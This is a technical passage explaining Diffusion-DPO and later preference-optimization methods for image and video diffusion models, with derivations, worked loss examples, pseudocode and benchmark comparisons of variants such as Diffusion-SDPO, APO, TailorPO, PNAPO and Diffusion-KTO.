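If a path has only two steps, with z equal to 4 at one and 0 at the other, the average of z is 2, which gives a loss of 0.127. The losses at the two steps are 0.018 and 0.693, which average 0.356. Diffusion-DPO minimizes the average of the per-step losses, which is an upper bound on the loss at the average z. The bound is loose when z differs between steps, as it does here, so minimizing it favours a generator that gets the preference right at every noise level over one that gets it right only on average.

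Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, point out that a fault in a finished image may come from an early step or a late one. Diffusion-DPO applies the same preference label at every step, without identifying which one caused the fault.

In the exact loss, the noisy images come from paths that the generator could have taken to the given picture, which are difficult to obtain. Diffusion-DPO approximates this reverse process with the forward one, adding noise to the picture with the same mixing formula as in ordinary diffusion training. The approximation would be exact if the generator undid the noising process perfectly, because its paths from noise to picture would then match the noising paths read backward. A well-trained generator comes fairly close, but preference training changes the generator,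 and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the match remains good. The final loss is also no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the exact one.

Restatements differ in the order of these steps. Majumder and colleagues and *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) apply Jensen's inequality first, while *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) introduces the noising process first. Both orders give the same formula.

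Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, attribute large estimation errors to the forward process. They instead run a deterministic sampler backward from each image to recover an approximate path the model would have taken to generate it. They report that training then converges more than twice as fast.

### The four denoising errors

Each step of a diffusion model draws the next image from a Gaussian centred on the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner image. Because the generator and the reference model use the same fixed spread, comparing their probabilities reduces exactly to comparing the squared distance of each one's centre from the correct centre. This squared distance equals the denoising error times a factor that depends only on the noise level. Implementations usually treat that factor as a constant, a simplification like the one Ho and colleagues made when they dropped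 the weights from the bound.

Write e(x) for the generator's denoising error on a noisy version of picture x, and e_ref(x) for the reference model's error on the same noisy version. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

L = −log σ(s · m)

m = (e_ref(x_w) − e(x_w)) − (e_ref(x_l) − e(x_l))

The scale s combines β, the number of steps and the constant factor. The margin m means the same as in ordinary DPO, except that improvement is measured as a fall in denoising error.

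Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, derive the same four error terms more directly. They start by defining a separate score for each denoising step, so they have no average over steps to move. The drawback is that this definition treats a person's choice between two finished pictures as a choice at every step.

For a worked example, suppose that at some noise level the reference model's error is 0.105 on the preferred picture and 0.120 on the rejected one. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the generator's error on the preferred picture has fallen to 0.100 and its error on the rejected picture has risen to 0.125:

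m = (0.105 − 0.100) − (0.120 − 0.125) = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.010

With s = 200, the input to the logistic function is 2 and the loss is 0.127. The generator now implies an 88% chance that a person prefers the first picture. The loss would be the same if the two errors had risen to 0.110 and 0.135. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) documents runs in which the error on preferred pictures keeps rising.

Real training uses larger scales. According to *Adjoint Matching* (2024), Wallace and colleagues recommended a β between 2,000 and 5,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), two open image generators. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as a typical combined scale. At that value, a margin of only 0.0008 gives an input of 2. Language models are trained with a β of, for example, 0.1, but the two βs multiply quantities of very different sizes, so a β in the thousands doesn't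 mean that the image generator stays thousands of times closer to its reference.

### One training step

The pseudocode below processes one preference pair. In practice, x_w and x_l are compressed versions of the pictures, and a batch contains many pairs.

```
take a prompt c, preferred picture x_w and rejected picture x_l
choose a random step t and random noise ε

z_w = √a_t · x_w + √(1 − a_t) · ε
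z_l = √a_t · x_l + √(1 − a_t) · ε

e_w = mean squared error of generator(z_w, t, c) against ε
e_l = mean squared error of generator(z_l, t, c) against ε

without computing gradients:
    ref_w = mean squared error of reference(z_w, t, c) against ε
    ref_l = mean squared error of reference(z_l, t, c) against ε

m    = (ref_w − e_w) − (ref_l − e_l)
loss = −log σ(s · m)

change the generator's weights slightly to reduce the loss
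leave the reference model unchanged
```

Each training step needs four network predictions, two of them with gradients, and generates no pictures. Both pictures in the preference pair get the same noise, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends because it removes some of the random variation from the comparison. Majumder and colleagues' formula gives each picture its own noise, which is also valid but makes the comparison vary more.

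Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* paper works out what this update does. It is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred picture combined with fine-tuning in reverse on the rejected one, and both parts have the same weight, which is the one from ordinary DPO with s in place of β:

weight = s · σ(−s · m)

In the example above, the weight is 100 at the start and about 24 once the margin reaches 0.010. Li and colleagues argue that this decline suits language models better than image generators. They say a language model can stop once it separates the good answer from the bad one, but fine visual detail takes many small updates. They also point out that a large s makes the weight change sharply around a margin of zero, which is why earlier methods needed tiny learning rates, such as 10⁻⁸. In their version, the weight changes linearly and never reaches zero, and the reference model slowly follows the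 generator. They report better results than earlier forms of Diffusion-DPO on three generators.

### The flow-matching form

Most new image generators use flow matching and predict a velocity instead of noise. The loss carries over with one substitution. Each of the four errors becomes a velocity error:

e(x₀) = ‖v̂(xₜ, t, c) − (x₀ − ε)‖²

The substitution follows from the straight line between noise and data, on which ε = xₜ − t · v, where v is the velocity. A velocity prediction therefore also gives a noise prediction, whose squared error is t² times that of the velocity prediction. A literal translation of Diffusion-DPO would therefore multiply the scale by t², which is 0 at pure noise and 1 at the clean picture.

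Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, tried the literal translation on a video generator and got visual artifacts and over-optimization. They attribute this to the factor shrinking β at the noisiest steps, which weakens the reference model's constraint there. A constant β was more stable and gave better results on all three measures they used: visual quality, motion and faithfulness to the prompt.

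*Linear-DPO* derives the flow-matching loss more carefully. A flow model follows its velocity without any randomness, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues replace the deterministic sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of noisy images at every moment, then repeat the Diffusion-DPO derivation. They get a different factor in front of the velocity errors, which they also set to a constant. The two papers derive different weightings for the steps but both use a constant β instead, so the case for that choice rests more on experiments than on theory.

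*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using Diffusion-DPO to train an image generator on human-annotated pairs, with extra loss terms that keep the error on rejected images from growing without limit.

### Stable Diffusion XL and Pick-a-Pic

Wallace and colleagues' main experiment fine-tuned SDXL, a leading open generator in 2023, on the second release of Pick-a-Pic. According to *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024), that release contains 851,293 pairs, excluding ties, across 58,960 prompts. Wallace and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the resulting images. They also released their fine-tuned copies of SDXL and of the older, weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5.

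Gu and colleagues ran the released models on the HPSv2 test prompts and compared them with the original generators. They also trained their own copies by supervised fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better in every column.

| Generator | Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 26.93 | 20.95 | 5.55 | 0.345 | 0.08 |
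| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | supervised | 27.88 | 21.50 | 5.82 | 0.353 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 27.23 | 21.40 | 5.68 | 0.352 | 0.30 |
| SDXL | none | 27.90 | 22.69 | 6.14 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| SDXL | supervised | 27.56 | 22.07 | 5.85 | 0.373 | 0.69 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 28.08 | 23.16 | 6.14 | 0.383 | 1.05 |

For SDXL, Diffusion-DPO raised the scores that take the prompt into account but did not change the aesthetics score. *InPO* (2025) found the same pattern in its own test, with aesthetics at 6.11 both before and after training. The gains also depend somewhat on the prompts. On PartiPrompts, another standard prompt set, SDXL's ImageReward score rose from 0.67 to 1.03 while its HPSv2 score fell from 27.72 to 27.64.

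The increase in PickScore is partly circular. The increase in ImageReward is better evidence, because ImageReward was trained on other people's judgments. Still, these scores are all automatic, and none measures how often a person would pick the new picture over the old one.

### Labels from another model

Wallace and colleagues also trained a variant on AI-generated labels. The loss stays the same because it requires only a label for which image in each pair is preferred. A network can label any number of pairs for little money, but the generator then learns to match the network's labels, including the mistaken ones.

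A later blind test with human judges in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* suggests that errors in the AI labels matter. One generator was trained only on human labels, and another on a mixture of 25% human labels and 75% labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. The judges preferred the first generator's pictures overall, for visual quality, and for faithfulness to the prompt. The paper's own method, which corrects for errors in the AI labels, closed most of the gap with the same mixture. The judges still modestly preferred the generator trained on human labels overall, but the test found no clear difference in visual quality or faithfulness. The test used only one labelling model, and a better one might do less harm.

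### What the rejected picture adds

In Gu and colleagues' table, supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred pictures improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every score, by more than Diffusion-DPO did, but made SDXL worse on every score. They attribute this to the quality of the data. Pick-a-Pic's pictures came largely from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, whose output was much better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worse than that of the finished SDXL. *InPO* also concludes that Pick-a-Pic's pictures are worse than SDXL's own. A model trained to imitate pictures worse than its own gets worse, even if each of those pictures won its comparison.

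Diffusion-DPO uses the rejected picture as well as the preferred one, so its loss depends on the difference between them. Suppose both pictures in a pair have the same slightly muddy background, but the preferred one has a better face. The push toward the preferred picture and the push away from the rejected one have equal weight, so their effects on the background largely cancel, and the generator learns mainly from the difference between the faces. A generator can therefore learn from a pair even when both pictures are worse than those it usually produces.

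The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because Gu and colleagues trained the supervised models themselves, for 2,000 steps, but used Wallace and colleagues' finished models for Diffusion-DPO. This difference may affect the size of Diffusion-DPO's lead, but it doesn't affect SDXL's decline under supervised fine-tuning. In the video study by Liu and colleagues, the flow-matching version of DPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning.

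In another test by Gu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning easily outperformed Diffusion-DPO. They used editing models to redraw pictures from Pick-a-Pic in the style of Van Gogh, as pencil sketches or as winter scenes, with 10,000 pairs per style. They treated the redrawn picture in each pair as preferred and the original as rejected. They then measured the Fréchet distance between the preferred pictures and the trained generator's output, where lower is better. For the Van Gogh style, the distance was 15 after supervised fine-tuning and 92 after Diffusion-DPO with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 28 and 152 with SDXL. Supervised fine-tuning also gave lower distances for the other two styles on both generators.

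The measure favours supervised fine-tuning, because that method trains the generator to produce pictures like the preferred ones. But a gap this large also reflects a limit of the DPO loss. The loss falls as soon as the generator handles the preferred picture better than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, and this can happen long before the generator can paint like Van Gogh. Preference pairs indicate a direction of improvement, but they are a poor way to teach a generator something it can't yet do.

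Developers can first use supervised fine-tuning to bring the generator close to the desired kind of output, then apply Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL in the style test, adding Diffusion-DPO after supervised fine-tuning cut the Van Gogh distance from 28 to 26 and the winter distance from 22 to 20, but raised the sketch distance from 16 to 23. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding Diffusion-DPO made all three styles worse. Majumder and colleagues used the same order for sound, with one pass of supervised fine-tuning over their data and then four passes of DPO.

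## Diffusion-SDPO and why preferred images can get worse during training

Because only the margin counts in the Diffusion-DPO loss, a generator that gets worse at both pictures in a pair can end up with a lower loss than one that gets better at the preferred picture. Take the reference errors from the earlier example, 0.105 on the preferred picture and 0.120 on the rejected one, and suppose training raises them to 0.110 and 0.140:

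m = (0.105 − 0.110) − (0.120 − 0.140) = −0.005 + 0.020 = 0.015

At a scale of 200, the input to the logistic function is 3 and the loss is about 0.049. In the earlier example, where the error on the preferred picture fell to 0.100, the loss was higher, at 0.127.

Training can easily end up there. In practice, the error stops falling well above zero because the noise is never fully predictable, but nothing limits how far it can rise. It is therefore often easier to widen the margin by raising the error on the rejected picture than by lowering the error on the preferred one. The two pictures also share a prompt and usually the same added noise, so a change in the weights that worsens the network's prediction for one is likely to worsen its prediction for the other.

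*Diffusion-SDPO* shows this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each. Both errors tended to rise while the margin widened. With longer training, PickScore and HPSv2 improved at first, then leveled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated, with odd textures.

Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, saw the same thing in Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator. Both errors rose sharply as the loss fell, and the videos developed a grid-like blur. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, reproduced the collapse on two-dimensional data with four preferred and four rejected clusters of points. They suspect that the probabilities of preferred and rejected points both fall. Their plot doesn't settle this, because they report that a negative log-probability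 decreased, which would mean the probabilities rose.

Rising error doesn't always mean worse output. In *TANGOFLUX*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) found that a sound generator's error on both preferred and rejected outputs rose while its benchmark scores improved. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that speech can become less intelligible even as the generator gives expert speech a higher probability. The error on preferred outputs is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace looking at or listening to newly generated outputs.

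### The largest safe weight

Diffusion-SDPO, short for safeguarded DPO, weakens the push away from the rejected picture when that push would raise the error on the preferred one. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the generator's weights. Each gradient points in the direction in which its error rises fastest. One update changes the weights by

Δθ = −η · (G_w − λ · G_l)

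where η is the step size and λ is the weight on the rejected picture. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO has λ = 1. Its logistic factor changes only the length of the step, not its direction.

For a small step, the change in the preferred picture's error is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the step:

change in e(x_w) ≈ G_w · Δθ = −η · (‖G_w‖² − λ · (G_w · G_l))

The error doesn't rise, to this approximation, as long as λ · (G_w · G_l) is at most ‖G_w‖². If the dot product G_w · G_l is zero or negative, every positive λ meets this condition, because pushing away from the rejected picture either helps the preferred one or leaves it alone. If the dot product is positive, the largest safe weight is

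λ_max = ‖G_w‖² / (G_w · G_l)

Consider a model with only two weights, where G_w = (1, 0) and G_l = (2, 1). ‖G_w‖² is 1 and the dot product is 2, so the limit on λ is 0.5. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO, with λ = 1, changes the weights by (η, η). This raises the preferred picture's error by η and the rejected picture's by 3η, so the margin grows by 2η. With λ = 0.5, the change is (0, 0.5η), which leaves the preferred picture's error unchanged and raises the rejected picture's by 0.5η, so the margin grows by 0.5η. Ordinary training takes the harmful step because it widens the margin four times as much.

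### From weights to predictions

A real generator has billions of weights, and comparing two gradients of that size is slow. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this comparison lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Diffusion-SDPO instead uses g_w and g_l, the gradients of the errors with respect to the network's predictions. Apart from a constant factor, each is the predicted noise minus the true noise, which training already computes.

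By the chain rule, the exact limit equals ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l) times a factor ρ, which depends on how the weights affect the two predictions. Diffusion-SDPO doesn't compute ρ. It covers for it with a slack parameter μ between 0 and 1:

λ = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

The method caps λ at 1, and sets it to 1 if the dot product is zero or negative. With the example's numbers, a slack of 0.6 would lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.2. A training step now takes 184 seconds, and the scores are almost identical to those from the full gradients (a PickScore of 21.74 against 21.76).

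The update is guaranteed to be safe only under a linear approximation, so a finite step can still raise the error if the error curves upward sharply. The unknown ρ is a bigger problem, because the gradients with respect to the weights can conflict even when the gradients with respect to the predictions don't, and λ then stays at 1. The calculation also covers only one pair at one noise level, so an update that is safe for one image may harm another.

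The slack allows for these errors by weakening the push away from the rejected picture. But if μ is too high, the margin may stop growing. In the two-weight example, a λ of 0.2 lowers both errors, but the rejected picture's falls more, so the margin shrinks. *Diffusion-SDPO* recommends raising μ when the preferred picture's error rises and lowering it when the margin stops growing. Its experiments set μ to 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.6 on SDXL and 0.99 on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev.

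On FLUX.1-dev, a slack of 0.99 gave a typical λ of about 0.1. Without slack, the formula would have given about 10, which the cap would have reduced to 1, the ordinary Diffusion-DPO weight. So the protection in that run came more from the hand-chosen slack than from the geometry of the gradients. A test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is consistent with this, since a constant λ achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPSv2.

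### What the safeguard improves

The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, on the same scales as the earlier table.

| Generator | Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 26.97 | 20.88 | 5.49 | 0.348 | −0.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | supervised | 28.38 | 21.68 | 5.79 | 0.359 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 27.43 | 21.31 | 5.66 | 0.355 | 0.17 |
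| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-SDPO | 28.27 | 21.74 | 5.87 | 0.360 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | none | 29.00 | 22.90 | 6.13 | 0.385 | 0.90 |
| SDXL | supervised | 28.83 | 22.28 | 5.97 | 0.381 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 29.27 | 22.88 | 6.14 | 0.384 | 1.02 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-SDPO | 29.38 | 23.08 | 6.13 | 0.388 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, pictures generated after training with the safeguard beat those of plain Diffusion-DPO on 68% of prompts, averaged over the five scorers. But they scored about the same as pictures from supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because the generator was mostly learning to imitate Pick-a-Pic's pictures, which are better than its own. The training curves support this explanation, since the errors on preferred and rejected pictures both fell with the safeguard.

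SDXL is a better test because training it to imitate those pictures makes it worse. The safeguarded SDXL model beat the supervised one on every score, but its average win rate against plain Diffusion-DPO was only 55%.

Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits pictures, was trained on about 33,000 pairs. Plain DPO barely changed the model. With the safeguard, its HPSv2 score rose from 29.86 to 30.82, and its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow long prompts, rose from 83.7 to 84.8. GenEval stayed at 0.89. Its score rose from 4.00 to 4.11 on one editing test and from 6.42 to 6.60 on another.

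Fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on 186,000 pairs with plain Diffusion-DPO cut its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23. A learning rate 100 times lower prevented this drop but left the model almost unchanged. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, GenEval rose to 0.71 and all the preference scores improved. The paper reports no results for learning rates between these two, so plain Diffusion-DPO may work at one of them.

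All of these results come from automatic scorers and benchmarks. The paper reports no human ratings.

Human ratings support a similar remedy in video. Du and colleagues add the preferred video's own error to the loss, with a coefficient equal to the current weight of the DPO update. This doubles the pull toward the preferred video and leaves the push away from the rejected one unchanged, so the update points in the same direction as one with λ fixed at 0.5. They used real footage as the preferred videos and the generator's output as the rejected ones. In 495 comparisons of visual quality, people judged the result better than plain DPO's 262 times and worse 129 times, with 104 ties. On a broader set of 500 videos, they judged it better 169 times and worse 99 times, with 232 ties.

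### A geometric explanation

In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to the direction of the prediction errors. They start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie near a curved surface within the much larger space of all possible images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, perhaps with a different pose or sky, while moving off it produces something that no longer looks natural. Diffusion-DPO's squared error does not distinguish between these two kinds of movement.

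Their method, Anisotropic Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization (APO), uses the reference model to tell these directions apart. If a small nudge moves a noisy picture off the surface, the predicted noise should change a lot, because the model treats the nudge as more noise to remove. A nudge along the surface gives another plausible noisy picture, so the prediction should change little. The Jacobian J, a matrix of these sensitivities, enters a new measure of error. With δ for the true noise minus the predicted noise, it is

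‖δ‖² + k · ‖Jᵀδ‖²

This replaces each of the four squared errors in the Diffusion-DPO loss, and setting k = 0 recovers the original loss. It multiplies the squared error along a direction with sensitivity j by 1 + k · j². Wang and colleagues used k = 0.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that most sensitivities were between about 1 and 10, which gives weights from about 1.8 to 81. Computing J in full would be impractical, so they shift each noisy picture slightly in one random direction and run the reference model once more.

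The formula alone doesn't explain why this should keep a generator on the surface. It penalizes off-surface errors more heavily on the preferred picture, but it also rewards them more on the rejected one, because the loss still falls when the rejected picture's error rises. Both errors can still rise together. The evidence for APO therefore has to come from experiments.

In one experiment, a small diffusion model learned to produce points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, and the preference pairs favoured the right half. Diffusion-DPO moved points toward the right half but scattered many of them off the circle, while APO kept them close to it. With real generators, Wang and colleagues tracked the Fréchet distance between generated images and COCO photographs. The distance rose during training under both Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO, but under APO it fell from about 20 to 16.65 on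 Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the explanation is right, keeping the preferred picture's error from rising isn't enough to prevent drift. But a lower Fréchet distance doesn't mean people would prefer the pictures.

The paper's main result is an average win rate above 60% against other methods. The rate averages results from four automatic scorers (PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetics predictor), each used to pick a winner for every prompt. Comparisons with the untuned generators, which APO wins 77% to 81% of the time, raise the average considerably. Against other fine-tuned models, the reported rates average 60% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 56% on SDXL. Against Diffusion-SDPO on SDXL, they range from 55% to 58%.

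In a separate test on SDXL, forty people each saw 50 sets of pictures from the original model, Diffusion-DPO and APO, in shuffled order. They preferred APO's pictures in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. This is stronger evidence than the automatic win rates, but the test didn't include Diffusion-SDPO, so it can't show which of the two remedies people would prefer.

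## Losses that judge single steps, use single ratings or drop the reference model

Diffusion-DPO makes three assumptions that later methods relax. It applies a person's choice between two finished pictures to every noisy version of them, needs paired data, and measures improvement against a frozen copy of the original generator. The safeguards for preferred pictures keep all three assumptions.

### Labels for single steps

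Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that the label on a finished picture is often wrong for the steps that led to it. They criticize D3PO, a method closely related to Diffusion-DPO. D3PO generates two pictures, stores the noisy images produced along the way, and gives each noisy image the label of the finished picture it led to.

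Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each step, so one noisy image can turn into many pictures. Ren and colleagues define a noisy image's quality as the average score of all the pictures it could become. Suppose noisy image A becomes a picture scoring 8 or a picture scoring 4, equally often, while B always becomes a picture scoring 5. A is better, with an average of 6. But half the time A's picture scores lower than B's, and training then pushes the generator away from A.

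The steps also differ in that early ones settle the layout and late ones fill in texture. If people choose mainly by layout and composition, as Ren and colleagues believe, their choice is a poor guide to whether the late steps went well. This point applies fully to Diffusion-DPO, but the argument about averages applies less directly, because Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding noise to finished pictures and doesn't store real generation paths.

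Their method, TailorPO, compares the steps themselves. It starts from one noisy image xₜ and samples two candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image. It ranks the candidates, updates the generator, and continues from the better one. The loss is the DPO loss for that single step:

L = −log σ(β · m)

m = log(p(x_w|xₜ, c) / p_ref(x_w|xₜ, c)) − log(p(x_l|xₜ, c) / p_ref(x_l|xₜ, c))

Here x_w and x_l are the preferred and rejected candidates, not finished pictures.

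The shared starting image matters too. Each step draws from a Gaussian centred on the network's estimate μ, and in D3PO the two estimates come from different noisy images. If a change in the weights affects both estimates in about the same way, D3PO's update moves them in the direction

(x_w − x_l) + (μ_l − μ_w)

The first part points toward the preferred candidate, but the second points toward the rejected path and partly cancels the first. When both candidates come from the same image, μ_w and μ_l are equal and the second part is zero.

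People can't rank two images full of static, and ordinary scoring models learned only from clean pictures. TailorPO therefore scores the network's current guess at the clean picture, x̂₀:

score of xₜ ≈ r(c, x̂₀(xₜ))

The guess is an average over possible clean pictures, and the score of an average picture needn't equal the average of the scores. To measure the error, Ren and colleagues took a set of noisy images and finished each one 100 times. The estimated aesthetics score was off by about 5% at step 12 of 20, counting down to the finished picture, and by 0.5% at the last step. They didn't check steps 20 and 16, which are also used in training and where the images are noisier. The loss depends only on which of the two candidates scores higher, but two candidates from the same image can be so alike that a small error reverses their order.

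On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 prompts about animals, training with an aesthetics predictor raised the aesthetics score from 5.79 to 6.46 for D3PO and 6.66 for TailorPO. Training with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.65 to 0.95 for D3PO and 1.20 for TailorPO. With PickScore, TailorPO scored slightly lower than D3PO (20.34 against 20.40). Each comparison used the same scorer for training and evaluation, so these numbers mainly measure how well each method raises the score it was trained on.

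In a breakdown of TailorPO's aesthetics run, ranking single steps without a shared starting image scored 6.40, and adding the shared start raised the score to 6.69. The 6.40 is no better than D3PO's 6.46, although the random seeds differed. Most of TailorPO's advantage may therefore come from the shared start, and the evidence that labels based on finished pictures do much harm is weak.

Ten people also compared pictures from the fine-tuned models, with 225 pairs for each comparison, and preferred TailorPO's pictures to those from the other methods. All the pictures showed animals from the training prompts.

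TailorPO needs a scoring model and has to generate images throughout training, so it loses DPO's main advantage. It also inherits the scoring model's faults. When the score rewarded pictures that compress into small files, TailorPO, D3PO and a reinforcement-learning method all learned to produce blank backgrounds. Because candidates at late steps differ so little, a variant called TailorPO-G uses the scoring model's gradient to raise the preferred candidate's score further. It reached an aesthetics score of 6.96 when trained on that score, but training it on HPSv2 lowered its aesthetics score to 5.45, below the original generator's.

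### Pairs that keep their noise

*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the label on the finished picture but changes the noisy images. Diffusion-DPO makes these images by adding new noise to the picture, so they probably never lay on the path the generator took to produce it. Inversion-DPO reconstructs that path afterward, while Lu and colleagues store the starting noise when they generate the picture.

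Their method, Prior Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (PNAPO), is for flow-matching models, whose paths from noise to picture are nearly straight. It estimates a point on the path by mixing the picture with its own noise:

xₜ = (1 − t) · ε_stored + t · x₀

The loss is the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO, with the stored noise in each velocity error:

e(x₀) = ‖v̂(xₜ, t, c) − (x₀ − ε_stored)‖²

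Stored noise also weakens the objection about averages. The sampler in these experiments adds no fresh noise, so each noisy image on a path leads to exactly one picture. The path to the better picture is therefore better at every step by Ren and colleagues' definition, though the label still doesn't show which step made the difference.

Real paths curve somewhat, so the mixture is an approximation. Lu and colleagues' inequality, meant to prove that its error is never larger than Diffusion-DPO's, doesn't hold in general because its two sides average over different noise samples. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

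They generated two pictures for each of 20,000 prompts with the model they were about to train, and used HPSv2.1 to pick the preferred one. They also varied β, making it smaller for pairs with close scores and gradually halving it during training. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately on FLUX.1-dev, using median scores on the HPDv2 test prompts.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
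|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.95 | 30.50 | 6.30 | 1.175 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 6.31 | 1.185 |
| with stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 | 6.39 | 1.201 |
| with varying β | 23.00 | 30.96 | 6.37 | 1.197 |
| with both | 23.19 | 31.71 | 6.48 | 1.217 |

Stored noise helps more than varying β on every score. Combining them improves PickScore and HPSv2.1 by roughly twice the sum of their separate gains. The HPSv2.1 column is circular, but the GenEval score also rose from 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for Diffusion-DPO.

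Training took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO. Both methods make four network predictions per pair, so the difference is presumably due to fewer updates. Generating and scoring the 40,000 pictures takes additional compute.

In a small human test, ten people judged 20 pairs each. PNAPO's pictures won 56% of comparisons overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for matching the prompt. With 200 judgments, only the result for visual appeal is clearly above 50%.

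The main drawback is that the pictures must come from the generator being trained, so each new generator needs a new dataset. Lu and colleagues can't use pictures from FLUX to train Stable Diffusion 3, and they can't use Pick-a-Pic because it doesn't include the starting noise.

### Likes and dislikes without pairs

Many products collect ratings of single pictures, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Diffusion-KTO, which Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), can learn from these ratings.

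DPO needs pairs because subtracting one output's score from the other's removes the term β · log Z(c). With a single picture there is nothing to subtract. Diffusion-KTO instead compares the picture with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the generator has moved from the reference model, averaged over a batch of examples. Let s be the picture's implied score, meaning the fall in its denoising error relative to the reference model, times a scale. Up to a constant, the loss is

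L = 1 − σ(s − z) for a liked picture

L = 1 − σ(z − s) for a disliked picture

The function σ serves as a utility function, which measures how much an outcome is worth to someone. Its S-shaped curve comes from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in whose account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. They also found that losses weigh more than equal gains, which a plain σ doesn't capture.

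The curve changes which examples affect training most. When DPO gets a pair badly wrong, with an input of −4 to the logistic function, the update has 98% of its full strength. In Diffusion-KTO, an example the same distance below the reference point gets only 7% of the maximum weight, because the slope of σ is 0.018 there and 0.25 at its peak. This limits the influence of pictures that someone liked by accident, but also of correctly labeled pictures that are very hard for the generator.

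Diffusion-KTO was trained from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic choices, split into likes and dislikes. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, tested the released model on two sets of prompts, and it beat Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scores. On PartiPrompts, its ImageReward score was 0.59, compared with 0.35 for Diffusion-DPO.

But plain supervised fine-tuning also beats Diffusion-DPO on this generator, because Pick-a-Pic's pictures are better than the generator's own. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) report that, on Pick-a-Pic prompts, their method won 58% of automatic comparisons against Diffusion-KTO, 56% against supervised fine-tuning and 67% against Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO and supervised fine-tuning thus look about equally strong, and much of Diffusion-KTO's lead over Diffusion-DPO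 may come from imitating better pictures.

Diffusion-KTO still needs a reference model and lacks the direct comparison that a pair provides. A single dislike pushes the generator away from everything in the picture, including features that would largely cancel out in a pair. A dislike also can't distinguish a poor picture from a prompt that no generator could handle well.

### Learning from a whole list

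Diffusion LAIR, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses more than two pictures at once. Many of Pick-a-Pic's pairs share a prompt, so the pictures for one prompt form a list. Earlier list methods such as Diffusion LPO learn from the order of the pictures. Diffusion LAIR also uses the size of the gaps between the pictures' scores.

These scores come from PickScore, not from the people who made the original choices. For a list of N pictures with scores r₁ to r_N, LAIR gives each picture a weight:

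wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ) − 1/N

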